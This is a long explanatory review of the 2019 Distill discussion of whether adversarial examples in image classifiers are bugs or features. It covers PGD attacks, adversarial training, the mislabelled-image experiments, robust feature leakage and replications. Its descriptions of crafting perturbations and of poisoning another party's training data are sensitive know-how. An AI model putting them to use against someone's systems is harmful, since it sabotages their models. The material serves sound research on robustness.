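# The 2019 Distill discussion of whether adversarial examples are bugs or features

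## What was the discussion about, and how was it run?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed very slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. By 2019 researchers had known for at least five years that image classifiers have this weakness, but they still disagreed about the cause. On 6 May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples work because classifiers use real patterns in photographs that predict the right label but that people do not notice. On 6 August, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, several with new experiments, along with the authors' replies. Much of the argument depends on one odd result, in which a network learned to classify ordinary photographs from training images that all looked mislabelled.

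### Making an adversarial example

The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint speckle to the photograph and gave the result to GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures. The two look identical to a person because the speckle changed each colour value by only 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

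The speckle looks like random noise, but random noise of that size has almost no effect, because its many small changes tend to cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues instead worked out which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, and changed every pixel that way. Such images can still fool a classifier after being printed. OpenAI described a classifier that labelled a washer as a safe after someone printed the altered picture on plain paper and photographed it with a smartphone.

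An attack that could change a picture without limit would prove nothing, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. An L-infinity budget caps the change to any one pixel value, as in the panda case. An L2 budget caps the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attack may change a few values a lot or many values a little. Most of the experiments in the dispute use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats, frogs and horses. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues allowed their attacks an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of that size shifts each number by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

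The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class t that the model should output. The attacker then computes the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from t, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. PGD moves the image a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the image has now strayed outside the budget, PGD pulls it back to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats the whole thing. In symbols, each step is

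x_new = Π( x − α · ∇L(x, t) )

where α is the step size and Π is the pull back into the budget. Ilyas and colleagues took 100 such steps per image. An untargeted attack runs the same procedure but raises the loss for the correct class, and settles for whatever wrong answer comes out.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether PGD can be trusted to find the worst case by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that a much better attack could still exist within the perturbation budget, but the result suggests that gradient-based methods will have a hard time finding one.

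The same paper gave the field its usual defence. Standard training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss on unaltered examples as small as possible. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that search:

- standard training: minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y)
- adversarial training: minimise over θ the average of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) that any change δ within the budget can produce

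Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images and fits the model to the attacked versions under their correct labels. This makes the model more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered images. With standard training, Ilyas and colleagues' network classified 95.25% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under attack with the 0.5 budget. Their adversarially trained network classified 90.83% of unaltered images correctly, and 70.9% under the same attack.

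Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. An image altered to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture, even one trained on different photographs. There would be little reason to expect this if each network simply had its own flaws.

### Explanations before May 2019

Most earlier accounts treated the vulnerability as some kind of defect or accident.

- **Overfitting to finite samples.** A training set that is large enough to teach a model to classify well may be too small to teach it to classify robustly, and the attacks exploit what the model got wrong.
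- **High-dimensional geometry.** For some data distributions in spaces of thousands of dimensions, any boundary between classes must pass close to a large share of the inputs, whatever model draws it.
- **Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues held that networks behave almost like weighted sums, so that changes of size ε to n pixels, with weights of average size m, can add up to a shift of εmn in the output, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε.
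- **Boundary tilting.** The boundary that a model learns extends beyond the region where real images lie, and overfitting can tilt it until it runs close alongside them.

Ilyas and colleagues found each of these explanations incomplete. Geometry cannot fully explain adversarial examples if adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on the same data. Linearity does not easily explain why less linear classifiers are no more robust. They objected less to the shortage of data, which they thought compatible with their own view because a model that is not allowed to use fragile patterns has less information to learn from and so should need more examples. These objections do not rule out the older explanations as partial causes, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that they did.

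Ilyas and colleagues traced the vulnerability to features that generalise well, meaning that they also predict the label on new images. A feature here is, roughly, any measurable property of an image. Standard training optimises only for accuracy, so a classifier will use any property that helps, not just obvious ones such as ears and tails. If some faint texture predicts the label "cat" about as reliably as whiskers do, the classifier will learn to use it, and an attacker can then change the texture without changing the whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues called such properties non-robust features. The idea also offers an explanation of transfer, because two networks that learn from similar photographs will tend to find the same faint textures.

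### Two worlds

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In World 1, a classifier is sensitive to some direction of change that predicts nothing about the label. In World 2, the attack flips a feature that does predict the label. The paper's "cartoon" example of World 1 is a classifier that puts a large weight w on a single coordinate f(x). The rest of the dispute relies on this example.

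A classifier might output a score, above zero for dog and below zero for cat. Part of the score comes from sensible things like ears and muzzles, and the rest is w · f(x). With invented numbers, say the sensible part gives a dog photograph +2, f starts at zero, and w is 1,000. An attack that lowers f by 0.003 takes the score to −1, and the classifier labels the photograph "cat".

That much is the same in both worlds, but they differ in how f behaves in unaltered photographs. In World 1, f has no connection with cats or dogs. Its large weight is an accident of training, and it can go unnoticed if f stays near zero until an attacker changes it. In World 2, f tends to be slightly positive in dog photographs and slightly negative in cat photographs, so the weight on it improves accuracy.

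Training a second model on attacked images might show which world this is, which the attack alone cannot do. For each photograph, the experimenter picks "cat" or "dog" at random, alters the image slightly to push f towards that class, and labels it as that class, whatever animal it shows. The labels then match the sign of f but not the ears and muzzles, so a new model trained on these pictures learns that negative f means cat. In World 1, that rule is useless on unaltered photographs, and the model does no better than guessing. In World 2, the rule holds, and the model classifies them better than chance, even though its training taught it nothing useful about ears.

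Ilyas and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on real images, using PGD to make the nudges, and the new models classified untouched photographs well above chance. They took this as evidence for World 2, but the inference is less clear than the cartoon makes it look. The attack in the cartoon moves only one coordinate, while PGD can change thousands of values in a real photograph at once, and a new model might learn from other things in those changes. Two of the Distill comments focused on this possibility.

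Evidence that some adversarial examples exploit useful features (World 2) does not rule out others that are bugs (World 1). Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued that the two are not mutually exclusive and that actual classifiers have both kinds. Ilyas et al. replied that they had never meant to say otherwise, and listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they were not making, though their paper's title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had suggested it. Their claim that useful non-robust features exist still matters in practice. If all adversarial examples were bugs, robustness might emerge on its own as people trained better models with less overfitting. If useful non-robust features exist, a model without any such bugs can still be open to attack, and making it robust requires preventing it from using information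 that makes it more accurate.

### How Distill ran the exchange

The format was also an experiment. Ferenc Huszár, a researcher who discusses papers on a personal blog, had suggested that Distill try a "discussion article", which the journal had wanted to do for several years. Chris Olah facilitated the discussion and edited the comments, and Ludwig Schubert assembled the responses for publication. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) write in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the editors found some commenters through their existing work on the MIT results and approached others for their expertise in the subject. All parties could comment and respond before the final version appeared, which separate personal blog posts would not have guaranteed.

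Outside checks are especially useful in research on adversarial examples because a researcher has to act as both attacker and defender. Even a careful one can accidentally use a weak attack and report robustness that a model does not have. The MIT group had released its code, models and datasets, which made checking easier, and some commenters spent weeks on it. Gabriel Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reimplemented the experiment with the seemingly mislabelled images and got it to work. None of the commenters reported a failed replication.

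The six comments were:

- Justin Gilmer (Google Brain) and Dan Hendrycks (UC Berkeley), *Adversarial Example Researchers Need to Expand What is Meant by "Robustness"*
- Gabriel Goh (OpenAI), *Robust Feature Leakage*
- Gabriel Goh again, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*
- Reiichiro Nakano, *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*
- Preetum Nakkiran (OpenAI and Harvard), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*
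- Eric Wallace (Allen Institute for AI), *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*

In the published layout, the authors' reply follows each comment, and having the last word may make their case look stronger. But the comments also changed the paper. The revised text cites Nakkiran in the concession that vulnerability can have other sources, and Goh for an alternative mechanism behind one of the experiments and a weakness in the formal definitions.

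*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also went through conventional peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference held in Vancouver in December 2019. All three referees liked the paper, and two raised their scores after reading the authors' response. The meta-reviewer called it "a very good paper" and pressed the authors to make the changes they had promised.

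The most demanding referee mainly wanted clarity, and asked for the review of earlier work and the algorithms for building the datasets to be moved from the appendices to the main text. The referee also questioned the definition of a feature, which scores each feature separately, although the best information often comes from combinations. For example, if one class of points forms a ring around another, neither coordinate predicts the class alone, but the distance from the centre predicts it perfectly. The referee did not think this invalidated the paper, because the definition is broad enough to count that distance as a feature. The referee also challenged the claim that vulnerability is not inherently tied to standard training, asking whether some training methods might be prone to produce non-robust features.

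Another referee asked how much the mislabelled-image result depended on ε, the limit on how much each image could be changed. This was a good question because the experiment depends on those changes being small. None of the three reviews reports a new experiment, but the Distill commenters ran some.

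## Can a model learn from images that all look mislabelled?

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the cartoon experiment with real photographs. They had no list of the patterns that a network responds to, so they used an adversarial attack to find them.

### Building the datasets

The experiment has five steps.

1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs with standard training.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class and run PGD against the classifier until it sees that class.
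3. Discard the photograph's true label and write in the target class instead.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels, again with standard training.
5. Test the new network on untouched photographs that neither network has seen, marked against their true labels.

In the shifted-label dataset, the target for each CIFAR-10 training image is the next class in a fixed order: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck. Trucks wrap round to airplanes. For a photograph of a dog, the target is therefore "frog". PGD alters the photograph in 100 steps, each of which moves it an L2 distance of 0.1 in the direction that most lowers the first network's loss for "frog". The total change is limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, so five steps are enough to reach the limit, and the other 95 can lower the loss further within it. A person still sees the same dog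 in the result, but the first network, a ResNet-50 (a common image classifier with 50 layers), classifies it as a frog, and the picture goes into the new training set with that label.

The random-label dataset differs only in the choice of target, which a program draws at random from all ten classes. The dog's target might be "ship" or "cat". One time in ten it is "dog" and the picture keeps its correct label, so only nine-tenths of this dataset looks mislabelled. The correctly labelled tenth doesn't help a model learn what dogs look like, because pictures of ships get the label "dog" just as often as pictures of dogs do.

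Ilyas and colleagues also built both datasets from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs from 203 ImageNet categories into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They allowed a larger L2 budget of 3, but these pictures also have far more pixels. If the attack spreads the budget evenly over a picture of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, each value again changes by about two brightness steps.

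### Why there are two versions

Both datasets are meant to break the link between a photograph's visible content and its label. They do so to different degrees. For the two-class case, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues measure how well a feature f predicts the label by the average of y · f(x). A positive average means that the feature is useful, zero means that it is uninformative, and a negative average means that it points to the wrong class. They aimed for these signs:

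| Kind of feature | Ordinary photographs | Random-label dataset | Shifted-label dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, such as ears and muzzles | positive | about zero | negative |
| Non-robust | positive | positive | positive |

The attack only approximates this. In the random-label dataset, PGD may leave a faint trace of an ordinary frog feature in a picture it pushes towards "frog", and over thousands of pictures a model could learn from such traces. For this reason, Goh (2019) argued in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the two datasets need separate interpretations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the same worry was one of their main reasons for making the shifted-label version.

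The shifted-label dataset is a much harsher test. Every picture labelled "frog" shows a dog, and every picture labelled "dog" shows a deer. Ears and muzzles still predict the training labels very well, because every picture with a dog's face is labelled "frog". A network that learned this rule would do very well on its training data but get almost every real photograph wrong. To do better on real photographs, it has to learn something else from the pictures, even though the obvious rule already fits the training labels.

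### What the new networks learned

Ilyas and colleagues reported these accuracies on untouched test photographs:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing evenly among the classes | 10% | about 11% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because the ten classes are equally common. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 categories are breeds of dog or close relatives, so a model that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%. The new network's 64.4% is much less impressive compared with that than with the 11% expected from random guessing. There is no obvious reason the network would favour "dog", though, because every dog in the shifted-label data carries another class's label. A network that always predicted the most common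 training label would get every dog wrong. Still, with so many dogs in the test, the score depends heavily on how well the network classifies them.

If the shifted-label network on CIFAR-10 had followed the visible content, it would have scored close to zero, below even the 10% baseline. To check how far it did follow that content, Ilyas and colleagues also scored its answers against labels shifted by one class. The network matched the true labels on 43.7% of test photographs and the shifted labels on 16.2%. It gave some other wrong answer on the remaining 40% or so. So when it saw an unaltered dog, it was more likely to answer "dog", which it could have learned only from the faint patterns, than "frog", the label given to visible dogs in training. Engstrom and colleagues cite this as evidence that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. But this is not always so.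 When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an L-infinity attack, the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones.

To test whether any PGD perturbation would do the same, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network. Perturbations within the budget seldom change such a network's answer, so the attack should add little of the target class's faint patterns to the picture. With shifted labels, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would from those pictures. A network trained on the version with random labels still scored 25.2%, which is well above chance and hard to explain by non-robust features alone.

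Ilyas and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that their results depended on methods tuned to CIFAR-10's test photographs, which researchers had been doing for years. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers had collected later, the random-label network scored 55% and the shifted-label network 44%. Both scores were higher than the usual relation between the two test sets would predict. Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of training because they had no fair way to choose the best stopping point. Any images they held back from the altered datasets would have had wrong labels too.

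### The link with transfer

If attacks transfer because networks learn the same faint patterns, attacks should transfer better between networks that share more of those patterns. Architectures differ in what they learn easily, so some should share more of these patterns with a ResNet-50 than others do.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each architecture on the shifted-label dataset, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on untouched photographs. They also took a network of the same architecture with standard training on ordinary photographs and counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The attacks transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from the shifted-label data.

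A second network can count as fooled if it gives any wrong answer, and a perturbed image might cause one for reasons unrelated to the class the attacker chose. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the count, treating an attack as successful only if the second network gave that exact class, and found that the relationship still held.

The plot has only five points, and all the attacks came from one kind of network. The relationship could also partly reflect how closely each architecture resembles a ResNet-50. The Distill exchange produced a better check. Nakkiran had built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about real photographs. When Engstrom and colleagues added that dataset to the plot, it fell on the same line as the others. This is decent support for the idea that what transfers between networks is also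 what a new network can learn from.

### Repeating the experiment

According to Engstrom and colleagues, Goh reproduced both the random-label and the shifted-label results in 2019 with L2 attacks, and Nakkiran reproduced the shifted-label result that year with L2 and L-infinity attacks. Nakkiran used a smaller network (ResNet-18) than the original experiments, ten PGD steps instead of 100, and an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the original. His accuracies were lower than 43.7% but far above chance. He reported that the effect was easy to produce and persisted under many changes to the settings.

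Nakkiran also noticed that the result gives a way to sabotage someone else's training data. The class names are arbitrary, so an attacker can shift them all back by one. The dog that PGD has pushed towards "frog" then gets its correct label, "dog", and the new network learns that faint frog patterns mean "dog". It will likewise call real dogs "deer" and real cats "birds". The pictures in such a dataset all look normal and have correct labels, but a network trained on it gives wrong answers.

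Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) carried out this kind of sabotage in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images with 250 steps of PGD, within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and kept the correct labels. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified only 6.25% of unmodified images correctly, which is worse than guessing, compared with 94.56% after training on clean images. Random noise of the same size only lowered accuracy to 90.52%, so the damage came from the direction of the changes. When they perturbed each class towards one fixed other class, the mistakes fitted Nakkiran's argument. For example, a network trained on dogs perturbed towards "cat" mistook clean cats for dogs.

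They then replaced the correct labels with the wrong ones that the attacked network gave to the perturbed images. Accuracy on untouched photographs rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The images were the same in both cases, so the model learned far more from labels that look wrong to a person than from the correct ones. The figure is not directly comparable with the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times their limit. The attack could also push each image towards whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, so the labels were neither random nor a fixed shift of the correct ones.

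Another of their results fits the same explanation. Adversarial training brought accuracy on the sabotaged data back up to 83.01%. A network that cannot use the faint patterns has to rely on the visible dog, which is correctly labelled in this dataset.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent replication, rebuilt both CIFAR-10 datasets. It reports 62.0% accuracy with random labels, within two points of the original result, and 33.4% with shifted labels, about ten points below the original. The paper does not discuss the gap. One possible cause is that its usual training recipe randomly flips, crops, rotates and recolours the images, whereas Ilyas and colleagues switched off such alterations for the shifted-label network. Together with Nakkiran's lower figures, these results suggest that the shifted-label effect is real but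 that its size depends a good deal on training details. This is plausible because two rules compete in the dataset, and small changes can make the network favour one or the other.

All of these experiments used photographs of everyday things. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version on five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 100 PGD steps. The new networks clearly beat chance on all five. They reached 59.24% on the tissue slides (PathMNIST), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. These scores are balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, so a network could not do well just by naming the most common class. This avoids the problem with the dogs in Restricted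 ImageNet. But Mouton and colleagues did not try shifted labels, so Goh's concern about faint traces of ordinary features applies to their results too.

### What the replications leave open

At least five groups have now obtained the effect with their own networks, and between them they have varied the attack, the size of the perturbation, the architecture and the kind of image. A coding error or a lucky run is no longer a serious explanation. An accidentally weak attack could not explain the effect either, since it would put less of the target class into each image, making the result harder to obtain.

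So PGD perturbations carry information that helps to classify real photographs. Repeating the experiment cannot show what kind of information it is. Ilyas and colleagues think it is natural patterns too faint for people to notice. Some of it could instead be ordinary features in very small amounts, at least when the labels are random. Or the altered images could record how the first network behaves, and the new network could learn to imitate it. To test for imitation, Fowl and colleagues had the first network label pictures of house numbers, which have nothing to do with its ten classes, and trained a new network on them. That network came nowhere near the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is evidence against the simplest form of the imitation idea, but pictures so unlike the originals may just be a poor way to pass on what the first network learned.

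The result also does not hold for every kind of adversarial example. It holds for those made with ordinary PGD, but Crawford and colleagues confirmed that a new network learns next to nothing from the kind that Nakkiran designed not to transfer.

The accuracies also don't measure how much a normal network depends on faint patterns. Comparing 63.3% with 95.3% doesn't show that about two-thirds of the original network's ability comes from non-robust features. On the tissue slides, Mouton and colleagues got 59.24% from a network that had only the perturbations to learn from, 76.08% from an adversarially trained network that relied mainly on robust features, and 88.55% from a network that could use everything. The two kinds of feature evidently overlap in the information they provide about an image, since discouraging the non-robust ones lowered accuracy by only about 12 points, far less than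 the 59% that a network reached with them alone.

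## Could faint traces of ordinary features explain the result?

The random-label experiment doesn't restrict PGD to patterns that people miss. Pushing a photograph of a dog towards "cat" may also make the dog's ears or fur very slightly more like a cat's, and a new network could learn from these traces. Goh called this "robust feature leakage". A robust feature is one that still predicts the right label after any change within the budget.

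If leakage explained everything, the experiment would reveal little about hidden patterns. The new network would recognise a real cat by its ears and whiskers, as a person does, and only the network's training pictures would be strange.

### How a small trace can teach a model

Engstrom and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a single feature f, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The budget is 0.1. If f changes by the same amount as the input, an attack can move it by only 0.1, far too little to change its sign, so f is robust. With "cat" written as +1 and "dog" as −1, random labels produce four equally common cases:

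| Photograph | New label | f before the attack | f after the attack | Label × f after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat (+1) | +1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Cat | dog (−1) | +1 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | cat (+1) | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | dog (−1) | −1 | −1.1 | +1.1 |

Before the attack, the average of label times f is zero, so f says nothing about the new labels. Afterwards it is 0.1.

Even a trace this faint can be enough for high test accuracy. Suppose the new model uses only f and fits its weight by least squares, which gives about +0.1. On its training data the model does no better than chance, because the sign of f matches the label in only half the cases. But on untouched photographs any positive weight, however small, puts every cat on one side and every dog on the other, so the model scores 100%. Real data is much noisier, and a trace has to stand out from the accidental correlations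 in 50,000 training pictures.

Swapping the labels, so that every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", leaves only the two middle rows of the table. The average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. The attack again moves f slightly toward "cat" for each dog, but f still strongly indicates the class opposite to the new label. A model fitted to f would therefore misclassify every unmodified photograph.

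The same reasoning applies to the ten-class version, in which dogs are labelled "frog" and frogs are labelled "horse". A flexible network could learn that a faint trace of frog means "frog" while a whole frog means "horse". That rule fits the training data, but real photographs of frogs show whole frogs, so the network would label them "horse".

### Goh's measurement

Goh measured leakage by training a model that could use only robust features. If the model could learn to classify real photographs from the random-label data, some robust features must have leaked into that data.

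This requires features that are known to be robust. Goh took ten from a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10. The model scores each class by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, and each score is one feature, f(x) = w · x. A change with an L2 size of 0.25 can shift a feature by at most 0.25 times the length of w, so the worst case can be calculated without running an attack, which might be too weak to find it.

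Ilyas and colleagues had defined robustness only for two classes, so Goh proposed two definitions for ten:

- For at least one class, the feature's average correlation with the label stays at zero or above under any change of size 0.25.
- The feature comes from a model whose predictions stay the same under any change of that size for at least 80% of test photographs.

The ten features satisfy both definitions, but neither is very demanding. The first lets a feature lose all its predictive value under attack, as long as it does not start to indicate the wrong class. The second requires stable predictions, which need not be correct. The radius of 0.25 is also only half the radius that Ilyas and colleagues used to build the datasets, so a feature could meet both definitions and still be non-robust at 0.5.

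Goh then fitted a linear classifier to these features on each dataset and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. It scored 23.5% after training on random labels and 6.81% after training on shifted labels, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The two-class example predicts a score below chance for shifted labels. A classifier that followed the shifted rule perfectly would score zero, but a linear one makes many mistakes, and some of them cancel the shift. For example, the rule labels ships as trucks, so a real truck that the classifier mistakes for a ship gets the right label. The low score also suggests that the attack had not reversed these features, despite its larger budget. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because PGD was attacking a ResNet-50 and was not aimed at Goh's features in particular.

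Goh described the 23.5% as a weak lower bound. The ten linear features behind it are weighted sums of pixel values, so they cannot represent an ear that might appear anywhere in a picture. A deep, adversarially trained network has many more robust features, and these might pick up traces that the linear ones miss. The bound also shows only what robust features could contribute, not that the network in the original experiment used them. That network could have classified the same photographs by non-robust features.

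### The right baseline

Goh compared the 23.5% with 88% and the 6.81% with 44%. The 44% is the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on shifted labels (43.7%), but the 88% appears to be the random-label figure for Restricted ImageNet (87.9%). Goh's features and test photographs came from CIFAR-10, where the random-label network scored 63.3%, so the 23.5% should be compared with that figure. Leakage then looks more important, because the robust features' 13.5-point gain over guessing is about a quarter of the full network's gain, rather than the sixth implied by the 88%.

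Ilyas and colleagues had already run something close to a nonlinear version of the test. When they built the datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network, the perturbations should have contained mostly robust features, and the new network was free to use them in any way it could. The results are close to Goh's:

| What the model could learn from | Random labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
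| Goh's ten linear robust features | 23.5% | 6.81% |
| Attacks on an adversarially trained network | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| Attacks on a network with standard training | 63.3% | 43.7% |

An attack on an adversarially trained network uses nearly all its perturbation budget to change robust features. An attack on a standard network can change other features more easily, so it should leak less. This suggests that leakage accounts for well under half of the 63.3%. But 25.2% is not a firm upper bound, because accuracy on real photographs fell during training and Ilyas and colleagues reported the final value.

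### The authors' reply

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that leakage was possible and called Goh's experiment a clever way to show it. Ilyas and colleagues added a footnote about leakage to their paper. But Engstrom and colleagues argued that it did not affect the main claim, because the shifted-label dataset controls for it. Goh agreed, and concluded that non-robust features plausibly drove most of the accuracy on that dataset.

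They also defended the random-label dataset, arguing that it shows that PGD alters real features of the data and that models can learn from images that look mislabelled to people. Both points hold even if there is a lot of leakage. But neither establishes whether people can see those features, so the evidence on that question has to come mostly from the shifted-label result.

Shifting the labels lowers accuracy from 63.3% to 43.7%, but this drop of about 20 points combines two effects. The shift removes any help from leaked robust features, and it also adds strong robust features that point to the wrong class. The drop therefore can't be used to estimate leakage alone, and 43.7% probably understates how well a network could do with only non-robust features.

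### Later measurements

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated Goh's test with features from deep networks, but for a special kind of attack called a universal perturbation. This is a single pattern that an attacker can add to many different images to push a network towards a chosen class. These patterns often resemble their target when magnified. One for "bird", for instance, seems to contain faint bird heads, so leakage was an obvious possible explanation.

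The experiment used photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and assigned them random labels. A new network trained on universal perturbations, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, scored 26.5% on unmodified photographs, compared with 78.7% for perturbations made separately for each image. Guessing would score 10%, so the universal perturbations gave a gain of only 16.5 percentage points, and leakage from ordinary features might account for all of it.

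With shifted labels, the new network still scored up to 19.1%. Park and colleagues then took several networks already trained on ordinary photographs, kept their features fixed, and fitted only a new final layer to the universal-perturbation data with random labels:

| Source of the fixed features | Accuracy on untouched photographs |
|---|---|
| The attacked network | 36.9% |
| A standard network with a different random start | 35.0% |
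| A standard network with a different architecture (VGG16) | 26.4% |
| An adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

Park and colleagues concluded that leakage occurs but cannot account for the whole signal. The 19.1% supports this conclusion better than the table does. They compared the 22.3% with the 26.5% from a network trained from scratch, but fixed features have an advantage because they come from networks that have already learned the classes from correct labels. It is also unclear how much of the gap between the adversarially trained network and the standard ones comes from robustness, since changing the architecture alone lowered accuracy by almost nine points.

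However, some of the 22.3% may come from non-robust features, because the adversarially trained network's features were only partly robust. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 59.2% under attack.

Another of their tests avoids training on the perturbed data. If a universal perturbation works by slightly changing robust features, making it stronger should eventually affect a robust network too. Park and colleagues scaled up a perturbation towards "bird". It fooled standard networks more and more often, but the adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried, even though it did respond to a universal perturbation made for it. The result is evidence against leakage as the main source of the signal, although a new model trained on thousands of pictures could still learn from a trace too weak to change a fixed network's prediction.

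They did not run these leakage tests on ordinary perturbations, which matter more for the original dispute, but they did try two L2 budgets. A new network trained on ordinary perturbations scored 76.6% with a budget of 3 and 74.5% with a budget of 6. In the one-feature example, doubling the budget doubles the trace, so if leakage explained most of the accuracy, one might expect the larger budget to help. This is weak evidence against leakage, because even a small trace can sometimes be enough for high accuracy.

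### When the two kinds of feature overlap

All these tests assume that one can separate robust features from non-robust ones. The bird heads make this harder to believe, because a person can recognise them after magnification, yet an adversarially trained network ignores them. Park and colleagues suggested that some non-robust features may be small-magnitude cues that people would find meaningful.

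*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a related explanation, that non-robust features in networks with standard training respond to small patterns that usually accompany larger, robust patterns people can interpret. A bit of feather texture, for example, usually comes with a bird. An attack that adds only the texture would change a non-robust feature, but it would also add a small piece of an ordinary bird. Goh's test would count this as leakage only if the robust model responded to that piece.

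The shifted-label experiment is less exposed to this problem. The new network learned to associate the texture, whatever we call it, with the correct class even though the whole visible animal pointed to a different one.

In recent work that used only random labels on medical images, Mouton and colleagues argued that any accuracy above chance must come from non-robust features alone, but leakage could also produce it. Their budget of 4/255 per value allows an L2 change of about 0.87 in a colour picture of the size they used, compared with 0.5 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, which leaves more room for leakage. Their 81.62% accuracy on pneumonia X-rays is particularly hard to interpret because there are only two classes, and a single leaked feature might separate them fairly well. They had already trained adversarially robust networks on all five image collections, so they could have tested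 for leakage by fitting new final layers to those networks' features, as Park and colleagues did.

Crawford and colleagues likewise said that only non-robust features predict the labels in the random-label dataset. But they also trained a network on shifted labels, and leakage does not plausibly explain that network's success on ordinary photographs.

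## Are some adversarial examples only bugs?

PGD changes an image in whatever way lowers the loss. When it pushes a photograph of a dog towards "airplane", some of the change may be a faint pattern that real pictures of airplanes share, and the rest may exploit an accident in the weights of one network. An adversarial example that relies only on such accidents is a bug. Nakkiran wanted to make examples of this kind, so he needed an attack that avoided the airplane patterns.

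### Keeping the target class out of the perturbation

Nakkiran pictured natural images as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values. On this view, the gradient that PGD follows has one part that runs along the surface and another that points off it. A step along the surface makes the dog photograph slightly more like a real picture of an airplane, perhaps by turning the background bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. A step off the surface changes the network's answer without making the photograph look more like anything. PGD combines both kinds of step, and Nakkiran wanted only the one that points off the surface.

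Nobody knows the exact shape of this surface, so he used other networks as a guide to it. He trained the network he meant to attack, f, and then ten more of the same architecture (ResNet-18) on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, each from a different random start. The ten should respond to the patterns that such networks generally learn from the data, but not to the accidents of f. His attack looks for an image x that minimises

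L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where t is the target class, y is the true class and f_1 to f_10 are the other networks. The target term, on the left, is small when f classifies the dog as an airplane. The true-class term, on the right, is small when the ten other networks still classify it as a dog. Each step works as in PGD, with the extra gradient added:

x_new = Π( x − α · [ ∇L(f, x, t) + average over i of ∇L(f_i, x, y) ] )

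A bluer background would lower the target term, but it would also lower the ten other networks' confidence in the dog class and so raise the true-class term. Such a change therefore helps the attack little, and changes that affect f alone help it most.

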